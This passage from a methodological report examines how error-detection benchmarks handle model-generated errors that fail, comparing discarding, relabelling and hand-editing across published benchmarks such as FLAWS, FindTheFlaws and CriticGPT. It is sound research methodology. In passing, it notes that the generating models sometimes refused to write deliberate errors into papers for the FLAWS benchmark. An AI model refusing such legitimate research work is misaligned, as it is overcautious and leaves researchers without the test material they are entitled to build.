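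A researcher who knows each item's type can correct the imbalance by calculating the detection rate for each type and averaging the rates with the intended weights. In the example, (90 + 50) / 2 gives 70% again. The estimate is less precise because the structural rate is now based on 25 items, which raises that rate's standard error from about 7 points to 10. Reweighting can't correct the estimate if a type has no surviving items, or if the failed items within a type would have been harder than the surviving ones.

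Some researchers discard requests before the generator sees them. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of false statements in peer reviews of scientific papers, first checked which categories of error could apply to each sentence. An error about a number, for example, needs a sentence with a number in it. A language model then removed the combinations of sentence and category that did not fit naturally. This screening should prevent many failed items, but it makes the selection harder to see because unsent requests do not appear in a count of failures.

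### Relabelling

If the generator solved the problem correctly, the researcher can change the label to "correct" and use the answer to measure false alarms, much as FBI does with its score-invariant answers. The 30 failed items in the example could provide up to 30 such controls, but someone must first confirm that each whole answer is right.

These controls are also an unusual sample of correct answers. Twenty-five of the 30 would come from requests for structural errors, so they would cluster on questions where the generator rarely produced errors even when asked. Some might still contain hedging written to imitate a student, which could make a detector more likely to flag a correct answer as wrong.

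When a draft contains a different error from the one requested, the researcher can relabel it with the error it contains. This keeps the item but can distort the mix of errors further. If 10 of the 25 failed structural items contain slips, relabelling those and dropping the other failures gives 55 slips and 25 structural errors. The detection rate is then 77.5%, further from the intended 70% than if the researcher had discarded every failed item.

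### Editing

The remaining option is to write the requested error into the failed item by hand. In the flower-bed problem, an editor would replace "(8 × 5) ÷ 2 = 20" with "8 × 5 = 40" in step 2 and change the cost in step 3 from $60 to $120. The item keeps its question and label, and the benchmark keeps its planned number of items.

Hand-editing takes skilled labour because the editor has to understand the question well enough to invent a plausible mistake and carry its consequences through the rest of the answer. A second person should then check the result. Hand-editing also biases the data toward mistakes the editor happens to think of.

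The hand-edited items will also be unevenly spread across error types. In the example, people would have written half of the structural errors but only a tenth of the slips. If the detector did worse on structural errors, the researcher could not immediately tell whether this was because of the type of error or because people wrote more of those items. The section on scores covers how large this effect can be.

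### What researchers have done in practice

In several large benchmarks, people checked model-written errors but did not rewrite them. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FinED-Bench, a set of 973 Chinese financial documents containing 4,123 injected errors of 15 types. GPT-4o used financial experts' examples of common mistakes to write errors into passages from the documents, then checked whether each error suited its context. For calculation errors, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write out the formulas connecting the numbers instead of giving a verdict.

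Five experts reviewed what was left, with three of them looking at each error. Their instructions were to delete an error in any of these cases:

- The altered sentence was actually correct.
- The change would introduce a further error.
- A reader could not infer the mistake from the context.

Agreement beyond chance was high, at 0.89 out of 1. The experts' instructions did not provide for rewriting an item, but experts could revise the definitions and examples in GPT-4o's prompt so that it would write better errors next time. This is a useful alternative to hand-editing because other researchers can rerun the improved prompt. However, the experts did not follow every instruction strictly. The limit was four errors per document, and the finished benchmark averages 4.2.

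He and colleagues also changed the mix of errors on purpose. They raised the share requiring financial reasoning from 17.8% in 50 real documents to 26.8% in the benchmark, and lowered the share of general knowledge errors from 54.5% to 42.9%. Qwen3-14B, one of the models they tested, found and correctly classified 37.5% of the benchmark's errors. If its rate for each category stayed the same, that figure would be about 40% under the mix in the real documents. Readers can make this adjustment because the paper reports both mixes, which would not be possible if unrecorded discards had shifted the mix.

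*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for mistakes in optimization models, which describe a decision mathematically so that a program can find the best option. The team listed 83 types of error and aimed to make 30 cases of each, adding a single error to one of 484 correct reference models each time. Experts in operations research led this work and checked each case against the correct original and the recipe for the error. The paper also records the cases the team could not build.

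| Where the error occurs | Types listed | Types with no case | Cases built | Cases if every type had 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (the goal) | 18 | 8 | 271 | 540 |
| Variables (the choices) | 18 | 3 | 355 | 540 |
| Constraints (the rules) | 31 | 13 | 257 | 930 |
| Implementation (the code) | 16 | 1 | 383 | 480 |
| Total | 83 | 25 | 1,266 | 2,490 |

Only 58 of the 83 error types produced any acceptable case, and 35 reached the target of 30. Constraint errors make up 37% of the types but 20% of the cases, so a plain average over cases gives them much less weight than their share of types would suggest. The gaps arose because the reference problems had no suitable place for some errors, not because the generator failed to follow instructions. For example, a problem where task order doesn't matter can't contain an ordering error. Filling these gaps would have required new problems rather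 than edits to existing items. The researchers kept only clean examples and reported the shortages, so readers can see what the benchmark cannot measure.

The largest discards were in *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of errors in machine-learning papers. For each of 623 papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 separately listed the main claims and then altered the text to undermine each one. The models sometimes refused to write false science, and the researchers discarded those cases. Early drafts often contained superficial or stylistic mistakes, so the researchers revised the instructions to require a conceptual flaw that fitted its surroundings and that a reader could detect from the text alone.

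A fresh copy of the generator then checked for artifacts as well as validity, removing errors that the text explicitly revealed or that repeated a limitation already stated in the paper. Next, the copy judged whether each error was too easy and tried to find it in the altered paper, having been told that there was one. The researchers discarded every error it found.

| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
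|---|---|---|
| Generated | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After removing invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After removing easy errors | 1,560 | 632 |
| After removing papers that would not compile | 1,287 | 468 |
| In the benchmark (one per paper) | 448 | 265 |

Discarding lowers the score here because it removed the errors a model could find. The best detector, GPT-5, located 39.1% of the errors in the benchmark when allowed up to ten guesses per paper. Those errors had already escaped a search by the model that wrote them, so the rate for all the errors the two models inserted would presumably be higher.

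The filter also biases the comparison between detectors. Before the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already missed once every surviving error that it wrote, and so had GPT-5. Xi and colleagues therefore left out each model's results on its own errors when they ranked the detectors. FinED-Bench may have the opposite bias, because GPT-4o both wrote and approved the benchmark's errors, and a model may well approve errors that it finds easy to recognise. GPT-4o then came first among the models tested.

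No one edited the errors in FLAWS by hand. Three researchers examined 58 of them, with two looking at each, and found 57 valid. The other was impossible to identify from the paper alone.

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result from a similar audit in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. They ran a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which an AI system wrote one review for each of the 22,977 papers in full review. To test the system, they created the SPECS benchmark by having GPT-5.4 write 783 errors into 120 papers from the previous year's conference. A program accepted an error if the passage to be replaced matched the source file and the altered paper compiled, but it did not check whether the new passage was wrong.

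Two people independently inspected 35 of the errors. They agreed that 22 were valid (63%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 77%), judged 9 too minor to mention in a review, and disagreed about 4.

| Aspect of the paper altered | Judged valid by both people | Detection rate of the AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 5 of 6 | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 3 of 7 | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 5 of 8 | 75.5% |
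| Correctness | 6 of 7 | 76.4% |
| Significance | 3 of 7 | 44.8% |

The AAAI-26 system's detection rate was lowest for presentation and significance, the two categories with the smallest share of valid errors. One possible reason is that a good reviewer ignores trivial flaws, which the benchmark counts as misses. Seven audited items per category are too few to settle this. Dropping both categories would have raised the system's overall rate from 63.9% to 73.0%, and that of the simpler system used for comparison from 42.9% to 49.1%. The AAAI-26 system has the higher rate either way, so its lead is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Biswas and colleagues report the audit as a check on the benchmark and don't describe editing or removing any items because of it.

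### Arguments for and against editing

The main argument for editing is that it preserves coverage. If a generator fails on half of the requests for structural errors, discarding the failures removes items that might separate a good detector from a mediocre one. Editing can keep those items as long as the error is possible in the given question, which was not always the case in OptArgus.

Whether to discard a question also depends on how hard it is to replace. Xi and colleagues ended with no usable GPT-5 error for 358 of their 623 papers. That is tolerable when a conference publishes thousands of papers a year, but it would be a serious loss for a benchmark such as FindTheFlaws, where experts spent a long time on each question. An hour of editing may be much less work than writing and checking a replacement.

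Editing also preserves matched pairs. When a researcher discards a flawed answer, the correct answer paired with it also drops out of any paired comparison. This loss matters a lot in small studies. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), which tests whether models admit that a problem cannot be solved, started with nine pairs of problems and grew to 30 after nine proved too few to support a claim about the pairs.

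The most serious objection to hand-editing is that it gives editors too much freedom. They decide how conspicuous an error will be, and can make a benchmark easier or harder without meaning to. The risk grows when they have seen how the detectors perform. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 2,125 document-editing tasks, illustrates the problem, although a model suggested the repairs. The researchers ran two models on every task and flagged any task on which both scored below 80%. If the task's wording was at fault, they rewrote or deleted the task, then repeated the tests until no more changes were needed. This is a sensible way to find broken tasks, but only low scores triggered an inspection, so a flaw that made a task too easy would have gone unnoticed, and the repairs were likely to raise scores.

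*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) is a set of mathematical questions from a workshop. A question qualified if at most three of five models answered it correctly. Many contributors kept revising their questions, and sometimes the answers, after reading the models' replies, even when a question had already qualified. Discussing the replies also exposed mistakes, some of them major. Seeing model output can therefore help people correct a benchmark, but it can also tempt them to adjust its difficulty, and readers can't tell from the finished question which they did.

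Editing also makes a benchmark harder to reproduce. Biswas and colleagues present SPECS as a process as well as a dataset, so another group can apply it to a different conference. Xi and colleagues suggest updating FLAWS with new papers as models improve. A person's edits cannot be rerun, and two editors given the same failed draft would probably write different errors. Publishing the text before and after each edit lets others inspect the changes but not repeat the process on new material.

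A researcher who edits part of a benchmark can no longer describe all of its errors as model-generated. Whether that matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from the errors.

### When it matters who wrote the error

Editing a model's answer is defensible if the conclusion would still hold had a person written the whole answer, because the answer is then only test material. For example, a detector should flag "area = 8 × 5" for a triangle whoever typed it. By this standard, Biswas and colleagues could have had someone replace the minor errors in SPECS with serious ones, because they were comparing two reviewing systems and both would have read the same altered papers.

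Hand-editing fails the test when the generator's own behaviour is the result. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), models translated legal reasoning problems into code for a program that checks logic. When the code failed, the researchers returned it with the error message to the model that had written it, up to three times. If the code still didn't work, they marked the answer invalid. The share of invalid answers was 0% for Claude, 6.1% for GPT, 15.6% for Qwen, 23.6% for DeepSeek and 28.7% for Llama. Repairing the remaining code by hand would have erased these differences, which were part of what the researchers set out to measure. Hand-editing would also have ruined Yang and Li's measurements of how often a generator follows its instructions.

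Some benchmarks support conclusions about both the detectors being tested and the models that generated the data. FLAWS ranks detectors using the generated errors as test material, and that ranking would still hold if the errors were carefully edited. But Xi and colleagues also found that the GPT-5 errors that passed filtering were harder to detect than the Gemini errors that did. This compares the generators together with their filters, and a person's edits would confound it. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to edit for each claim separately, and those who want to make both claims can keep the original drafts alongside the edited ones.

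The test is harder to apply when a benchmark's errors are supposed to resemble those models make in ordinary use, because the detector reads only the text, while the claim of realism depends on where the text came from. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of benchmarks for detecting false statements by models, classifies benchmarks as natural, semi-natural or synthetic according to how their errors arose. Semi-natural errors are genuine mistakes made under conditions that researchers chose to make them more likely. Synthetic errors are ones researchers create directly, by altering or generating text.

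An error that a model wrote on request is already synthetic in this sense, and so is one that a person added to a failed item. Editing such errors hardly reduces a benchmark's realism, which was limited to begin with. Rewriting a natural error would reduce it far more. Who wrote the error also matters if researchers want to know whether a model overlooks its own mistakes, since a hand-edited mistake is no longer the model's own.

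### Rules to set before seeing any scores

Researchers can limit their own discretion by deciding how to handle failed items before they run a detector, for example by setting a maximum number of attempts. In the example, a single attempt leaves 30 items to edit. With three attempts, the expected number falls to about 6, nearly all of them structural errors, and with five it falls to fewer than 2. More attempts reduce human writing but give the generator more chances to substitute an easier error. A limit of three or five is reasonable if it applies to every type of error and the researchers report how many requests reached it.

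They also need to define failure. The deletion rules for FinED-Bench work well because an expert can apply them without knowing any detector's score. SPECS also needed a rule about how serious an error had to be. A rule against easy errors, as in FLAWS, is legitimate too, but it should specify which model judges easiness, because that model's results will not be comparable with other models' results.

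The definition should cover artifacts as well. *CatchBench* (2026) injects faults into records of AI agents at work and publishes a list of standards with a verdict on each. One standard was that a simple search for traces of the injection must not separate faulty records from clean ones. The first version failed completely, because the search picked out the altered step in all 188 faulty records and flagged none of the 188 clean ones. The paper reports this failure and says that a later version was developed while looking at the same data, which left that version's realism undetermined.

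The last rule concerns what an editor may change. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in logic and science, reformatted solutions from 15 models because the steps varied so much in length. Reformatting altered the content of fewer than 1% of the solutions, and any solution whose final answer had changed was excluded. A program can enforce a rule like that. A comparable rule for hand-edited items would let the editor change the step with the requested error and any later values that depend on it, but nothing in the question or the earlier steps.

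*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* discloses that it was extended from nine pairs to 30 after the first results came in. Its prespecified tests cover the 21 new pairs separately as well as all 30 together, so readers can check whether the result depends on the original nine, which prompted the extension. Researchers who revise their editing rules partway through could likewise report the items made under the new rules separately before combining them with the rest.

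## How hand-editing has been done in published benchmarks

Among benchmarks with published counts of edits, FindTheFlaws, a collection of five datasets for scalable oversight, has the most heavily edited answers. For the medical dataset, Recchia and colleagues picked questions on which a model made mistakes without being asked to. For two others, Modified TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond Plus, they asked models to introduce flaws, and people then reviewed the drafts and improved or rewrote many of them.

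### Modified TheoremQA

Recchia and colleagues started with 187 TheoremQA questions that had worked solutions. GPT-4 corrupted each solution, and the researchers reviewed and revised all the corrupted versions themselves. They also removed items, in some cases because GPT-4 had introduced no reasonable error. Ninety-five questions remained, each with one correct and one flawed solution.

By these counts, about half of the questions produced a usable pair, even with people willing to revise every draft. The counts do not give a failure rate for GPT-4, because some of the 92 missing questions were dropped for other reasons, and some of the remaining 95 may be failed items that the researchers repaired.

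Four of the corrupted solutions still reached the right answer, which can happen when a later step cancels the error or does not depend on it. The label "flawed" is still accurate for these solutions, but only because their reasoning contains an error. A detector that solved each problem itself and compared final answers would mark these four as correct. It would also flag the other 91 as flawed, a detection rate of 96%, without reading any of the steps. Recchia and colleagues guard against this with a second task, in which the detector must identify the first error in the flawed solution.

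Results on another of their datasets suggest that errors are unusually hard to describe when the argument containing them reaches the right answer. Python650 contains arguments about whether a computer program is correct. The best model explained what was wrong with 76.8% of the faulty arguments. On a subset of arguments that gave the right verdict on the program but misidentified its errors, the best model did so for only 40.1%. Human experts also agreed with one another much less on that subset (26.4% against 59.6%), so part of the drop may come from ambiguity in the items.

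### GPQA Diamond Plus

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A flawed solution to one of these questions has to argue for a wrong option. Recchia and colleagues gave experts a flawed draft solution for each question and asked them to make sure the errors were subtle and the first error was clear. The experts edited 165 of the drafts (83%) and accepted the other 33 unchanged. Removing unreliable questions left 191 pairs of solutions.

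In 19 cases the editors also changed the answer choices, most often because nobody could otherwise write an adequate deceptive argument. Suppose the flower-bed problem had the correct answer $60 and the wrong options $47, $71 and $95, none of which results from a natural mistake. An editor who replaced $95 with $120 could write a convincing but wrong solution that uses the formula for a rectangle. The new item is better for testing error detection, but it is no longer the original question. Any comparison between how well a model solves these questions and how well it finds errors in them should therefore use the altered options for both.

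The experts revised or rewrote 45 of the 191 correct solutions (24%). They changed flawed solutions more than three times as often, so if human edits are recognisable, they could be an artifact that hints at which solutions are flawed.

The paper's summary of its datasets omits most of this history. It describes the flawed solutions in GPQA Diamond Plus as "expert-written", although experts accepted 33 of the model's drafts. It describes those in Modified TheoremQA as "LLM-generated", although the researchers revised them all. These labels are misleading because a model drafted solutions for both datasets and people then reviewed or revised them.

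The conference version of the paper gives results for each dataset and task, but does not score modified and accepted drafts separately. The best model identified the first error in 69.1% of the flawed GPQA solutions. Around that rate, with about 165 solutions in one group and 33 in the other, separate scores would be so imprecise that only a difference of roughly 17 points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance. The experts also chose which drafts to accept, so even a large difference could reflect the kind of draft they accepted rather than the effect of editing.

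### Repairing an error or making it harder to find

It would be a mistake to conclude that the generator failed on 83% of the GPQA questions. An expert might change a draft because the requested error is missing, because it is too easy to see, or because the draft contains a second mistake that makes the first error unclear. In the flower-bed problem, where the generator had to use the wrong formula in step 2, the three situations could look like this:

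| Generated text | Requested error present? | Edited text | Purpose of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area = (8 × 5) ÷ 2 = 20 | No | Area = 8 × 5 = 40 | Repair a failed item |
| Using the wrong formula, area = 8 × 5 = 40 | Yes | Area = 8 × 5 = 40 | Make the error less obvious |
| Base 8 m, height 6 m. Area = 8 × 6 = 48 | Yes | Base 8 m, height 5 m. Area = 8 × 5 = 40 | Leave one clear first error |

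All three edits produce the same step 2, and each would add one to a count of modified drafts. Only the first is evidence of whether the generator followed the instruction to make an error. Recchia and colleagues' total of 165 combines edits made for these different purposes, so anywhere from none to all of those items could be failures to follow the instruction.

Some evidence suggests that many of the edits made errors harder to find. The experts were asked for subtle flaws, and Recchia and colleagues write on the project page that they largely designed the flaws to be difficult to detect. In FLAWS, far more drafts failed the filter for easy errors than the filter for invalid ones, although this is weak evidence because a model did the filtering.

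*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark for judges. A judge sees an instruction and two outputs and must choose the output that follows the instruction. For one part of the benchmark, the researchers had GPT-4 write deliberately bad outputs. Most were either correct, which made them unusable, or too obviously incorrect to test a judge. The researchers filtered for the most difficult candidates, then removed or modified items by hand to make sure that the preferred output was better.

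A person who edits an item after the difficulty filter can make it easier or harder than the version that passed. Rerunning the filter on edited items would catch such changes, but it would also give the editor another chance to tune the item against the models in the filter.

LLMBar also used a method that avoids the model's difficulty with writing wrong answers on request. The researchers took an output that suited a different but similar instruction and presented it as a response to the original one. In the flower-bed example, they could ask for the cost of covering a rectangular bed and present the solution as an answer to the question about a triangular one. If the two instructions are too similar, the borrowed output may be a correct response to both, and the researchers relied on the same manual stage to catch those cases.

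A benchmark maker could separate the purposes of editing by recording, before each edit, whether the draft contains the requested error and why the editor wants to change it. The first record gives the generator's failure rate. Without it, a high edit rate might mean that the generator did not follow its instructions or only that the editors had demanding standards.

### Do readers find the same first error?

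An edited solution is useful for the second task only if readers can agree on where it first goes wrong. Recchia and colleagues tested this by giving a model the correct and flawed solutions, labelled as such, and asking it to describe the first error. A second model judged whether this description matched the one from the solution's authors.

| | GPQA Diamond Plus | Modified TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|
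| Flawed solutions | 191 | 95 |
| Agreement in the 2025 version of the paper | 73.8% | 92.6% |
| Agreement in the 2026 version, using o3 | 78.5% | 90.5% |
| Best detector, without the correct solution | 69.1% | 87.4% |

The 2026 figures correspond to 41 mismatches for GPQA Diamond Plus and 9 for Modified TheoremQA. A mismatch can occur because the solution has no clear first error, o3 misread a clear one, or the grader failed to recognise that two descriptions meant the same thing, so these are not counts of bad items. If the solutions did not change between the two versions of the paper, the shifts of 5 and 2 points show how much the result depends on the models doing the checking.

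It is unclear which model was the grader. The 2026 version names Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gives the model identifier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so someone repeating the check would have to try both.

Agreement was lower on GPQA Diamond Plus in both versions, but this comparison cannot show that the experts' editing was the cause, because people revised the flawed solutions in both datasets and there is no unedited control. The datasets also differ in subject, and an error in a chemical argument may be harder to locate than one in a calculation. Different people did the editing, and the GPQA experts had instructions to be subtle. Any of these differences could account for the gap. To isolate the effect of editing, researchers would need to compare edited and unedited errors of the same type in answers to the same questions.

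The check is still useful for interpreting detectors' scores. o3 agreed with the authors on only 78.5% of the GPQA solutions even with the correct version beside each one, so a detector without it should not be expected to reach 100%. Recchia and colleagues infer from the gap between 69.1% and 78.5% that detectors miss some errors they could find if they had the correct solution. For Modified TheoremQA the gap is only 3 points, which is too small to support a conclusion with 95 solutions.

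### CriticGPT: people write all the errors

The 2024 CriticGPT study avoided uneven editing by having people insert every bug. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle bugs to the code in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, a process they called tampering. The contractors described each bug they added as if reporting it in a code review. That description served as the reference for judging whether a critic had found the bug.

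No generator had to follow an instruction to be wrong, so the study had no failed items in this report's sense. It did have errors that were too easy. The researchers gave contractors access to a critic model and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic has a chance *q* of finding a bug on any one attempt, the bug passes with probability

1 − *q*³.

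Under McAleese and colleagues' rule, a bug that the critic finds 50% of the time passes 87.5% of the time, and one that it finds 90% of the time passes 27% of the time, so the rule removes mainly obvious bugs. FLAWS discarded an error after a single successful search, which would let the same bugs pass only 50% and 10% of the time. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce their rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler to both the critics and the research team.

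The choice of critic could have affected the comparison between models. Contractors checked much of the training data against ChatGPT and much of it against an early version of CriticGPT. The test bugs came from the same tampering process, so ChatGPT had probably missed some of them at least once before the researchers used it as a baseline. This would make the baseline look somewhat worse.

McAleese and colleagues also tested critics on natural bugs. These came from ordinary ChatGPT answers that a human rater had scored poorly while pointing out a clear problem.

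| | Inserted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the error | A contractor editing ChatGPT's code | ChatGPT |
| Difficulty for people | Harder | Easier |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| Raters preferred the model's critique to a person's | More than 80% of the time | 62.8% of the time |

The model critics won on both sets, but by much less on natural bugs. The published interval for the 62.8%, from 60.5% to 65.1%, is narrow because it is a 69% interval. A conventional 95% interval would run from about 58% to 67%, still clearly above 50%.

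This difference does not measure the effect of hand-editing alone. A person had to notice each natural bug before it could enter the set, so these bugs are easier for people to find than natural bugs in general, which gives human critics a better chance. The 80% and 62.8% are also preference rates between critiques, so they depend on clarity and length as well as on whether the critique found the bug.

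McAleese and colleagues directly measured discovery of the inserted bugs, and both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more than the contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attribute the contractors' lower rate mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular programming libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs.

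Compared with ChatGPT, a version of CriticGPT trained on edited answers, but without the researchers' later search procedure, did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned not to report many kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted. But models trained without any edited answers did much worse on both kinds of bug, according to an automated evaluation by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that the training signal was noisier because raters agreed less when they had no known bug to refer to.

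The study also shows why editors should not grade responses to their own edits. During data collection, each contractor inserted a bug and then ranked several critiques of the altered code, including one made from the contractor's own description. Contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did. For the evaluation, McAleese and colleagues made sure that nobody rated their own critique.

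The dataset came from data used to train ChatGPT and was not released. Other researchers therefore cannot compare the code before and after tampering or count how many lines a typical contractor changed.

### WANLI: few edits and many new labels

At the other extreme, *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) kept human revisions in only 3.54% of its examples. The dataset tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Although it does not test error detection, its generator also often failed to write what the researchers wanted.

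GPT-3 wrote new examples modeled on groups of existing ones that shared a label and a pattern of reasoning. A program removed defective drafts and kept those that a trained model scored as most ambiguous, in equal numbers for each intended label. Each of 118,724 drafts then went to two crowdworkers, who labeled it without seeing the intended label and could revise or discard it.

The researchers discarded a draft if either of the two workers reviewing it rejected it, which removed about 9% of the drafts. They kept a revision only if both workers had revised the text, and then picked one of the two versions at random. This left 107,885 examples, about 3,800 of them revised.

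The 3.54% is low partly because of that rule, which kept the original text if only one worker saw a need for changes. An edit rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an edit. If the two workers had decided independently, each would have had to revise about 19% of the examples for both to revise 3.54%, and about a third of the examples would have had a revision from at least one worker. Their decisions were surely correlated, since a garbled sentence looks garbled to everyone, so the share that at least one worker revised is probably much lower than a third, though it is higher than 3.54% unless the workers always agreed.

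Most of the workers' corrections were to labels. A third of the drafts they received were supposed to be contradictions, but only 15% of the finished examples have that label. The dataset has about 16,000 contradictions, whereas an even split would have given about 36,000. Liu and colleagues accepted the workers' labels and the resulting imbalance. Rewriting the failed contradictions would have preserved the balance but required perhaps 20,000 substantial edits.

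They suggest that contradictions were hard for GPT-3 because its training text consisted mostly of sentences that fit together. Another explanation is that developers train models to be correct, but the study tested neither. GPT-3 is far weaker than current generators, so its failure rate is a poor guide to theirs. The procedure is more transferable. The workers did not see the intended label, so it could not influence their answers, as the requested class could in Yang and Li's experiment.

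Liu and colleagues asked workers to change as little as possible and to discard anything that needed extensive repair. The revisions mostly fixed awkward wording or clarified the relationship between the two sentences, for example by settling what a pronoun referred to. About three quarters left a sentence at most one word shorter or two words longer. When pilots allowed freer revision, workers often reintroduced artifacts already found in datasets written entirely by people.

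## How hand-edited items can change a benchmark's score

When a benchmark contains both generated and hand-edited errors, a single detection rate for the whole benchmark is a weighted average:

*S* = (1 − *h*) × *M* + *h* × *E*

If people edited a share *h* of the flawed items, a benchmark's published detection rate differs from *M*, the rate on the unedited items, whose errors a model wrote. The difference is *h* × (*E* − *M*), where *E* is the rate on the edited items. If *E* and *M* are 20 points apart, the published rate differs from *M* by less than 1 point when people edited 3.5% of the items, the share of revisions in the dataset that Liu and colleagues built. It differs by more than 16 points when they edited 83%, as in GPQA Diamond Plus.

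### Restoring the mix of errors

The detection rates in this example are illustrative. In the earlier set of 100 requests, the generator failed on 5 of the 50 slips and 25 of the 50 structural errors. With detection rates of 90% for slips and 50% for structural errors, the intended score was 70%, and discarding the failures raised it to 75.7%.

Suppose people instead write the missing error into all 30 failed items. The benchmark again has 50 errors of each type, but the score now depends on how often the detector catches the errors people wrote. The table assumes it catches 90% of the edited slips, the same rate as for generated ones.

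| Edited structural errors caught | *M* | *E* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75.7% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 56.7% | 70.0% |
| 80% | 75.7% | 81.7% | 77.5% |

In the middle row, the detector does equally well on edited and generated errors of the same type, and the score is exactly as intended. *E* is still 19 points below *M* because 25 of the 30 edited items contain structural errors, which are harder for this detector. A gap between *E* and *M* is therefore not evidence that editing made items harder.

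The effect of editing shows up only within a type. For each type *t*, let *h*ₜ be the number of edited items of that type divided by the total number of flawed items, and let *E*ₜ and *M*ₜ be the detection rates on its edited and unedited items. The score then differs from the intended one by

Σ *h*ₜ × (*E*ₜ − *M*ₜ).

In the bottom row this is 0.25 × (80% − 50%) = 7.5 points. Editing the failed items brings the score closer to 70% than discarding them does, as long as the detector catches between about 27% and 73% of the edited structural errors. Outside that range, discarding them gives a more accurate overall score.

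### Reversing a ranking

Edited items can also change which detector ranks first. In a hypothetical case, detector A catches 80% of unedited errors and 40% of edited ones, while detector B catches 70% and 60%.

| Edited share *h* | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| 10% | 76.0% | 69.0% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 65.0% |

If model A leads by 10 points on unedited items and model B leads by 20 points on edited ones, B leads overall once the edited share, *h*, exceeds 10 / (10 + 20), or one third. In general, if A's lead on unedited items is *a* points and B's lead on edited ones is *b* points, they tie at *h* = *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the same model leads on both kinds of item, it leads overall at any edited share.

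Either ranking could be right. Model B may lead because it is better at detecting the structural errors that people had to write, which is a real ability, or because it is better at noticing that someone has tampered with an answer. Readers cannot tell which from a single score for each model.

### Working back from a published score

Readers who know only *S* and *h* can still put limits on *M*, because *E* must lie between 0% and 100%:

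(*S* − *h*) / (1 − *h*) ≤ *M* ≤ *S* / (1 − *h*).

*M* must also lie between 0% and 100%. For an illustrative score of 70%, the limits are:

| Edited share *h* | Lowest possible *M* | Highest possible *M* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| 19.5% | 62.7% | 86.9% |
| 30% | 57.1% | 100% |

The middle row uses the actual share of edited questions in a different kind of benchmark, *DIVKNOWQA* (2023), whose questions require both a database and ordinary text. Annotators checked 1,000 generated questions, approving 757, revising 183 and rejecting 60. The dataset includes the approved and revised questions, so annotators had revised 19.5% of it.

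The limits assume the worst about the edited items. If a pilot found that *E* was between 40% and 90%, the range for *h* = 30% would narrow to 61.4–82.9%.

By the same algebra, a detector that outscores another by more than *h* must also score higher on the unedited items. With 10% of items edited, a detector at 82% must beat one at 70% on the unedited items, however the two did on the edited ones. With a lead of only 5 points, either detector could be better on the unedited items. These limits don't include sampling error, which widens them further in a small benchmark.

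When a large share of the items is edited, the calculation narrows the possible scores on the edited items instead. In GPQA Diamond Plus, 83% of the flawed solutions came from edited drafts, and the best detector located the first error in 69.1% of all the flawed solutions. Its rate on the unedited solutions could be anything from 0% to 100%, which puts its rate on the edited ones between about 63% and 83%.

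### Do people write harder items than models?

No published benchmark appears to report separate detection rates for edited and unedited errors, and results outside error detection rarely separate edited from unedited items either. Liu and colleagues report their main results for their dataset as a whole. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) let crowdworkers approve, modify or reject questions that a model suggested. In their main results, they compare ways of choosing the suggestions but don't separate modified questions from approved ones.

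*Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* compares how well human-edited AI drafts and educator-written questions work in medical exams. The argument behind the study also applies to benchmarks. An editor can correct a question's facts and wording and still leave it unable to separate strong candidates from weak ones. But a comparison with educators' questions alone cannot isolate the effect of editing, because that also requires testing the unedited drafts.

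Better evidence exists on what happens when a model writes the whole item. In 2025, researchers used GPT-4-Turbo to recreate parts of two crowdsourced reading benchmarks. CondaQA tests reasoning about negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated and original questions in random order. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the originals. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%.

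The generated questions were nevertheless easier for the five models the researchers tested. The CondaQA figures are accuracies, and the DROP figures measure how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Model | CondaQA, crowd-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, crowd-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
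| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

All five models scored higher on the generated version of each benchmark. Their ranking on DROP stayed the same, but GPT-4o went from last to first on CondaQA. The researchers conclude that generated benchmarks cannot yet replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

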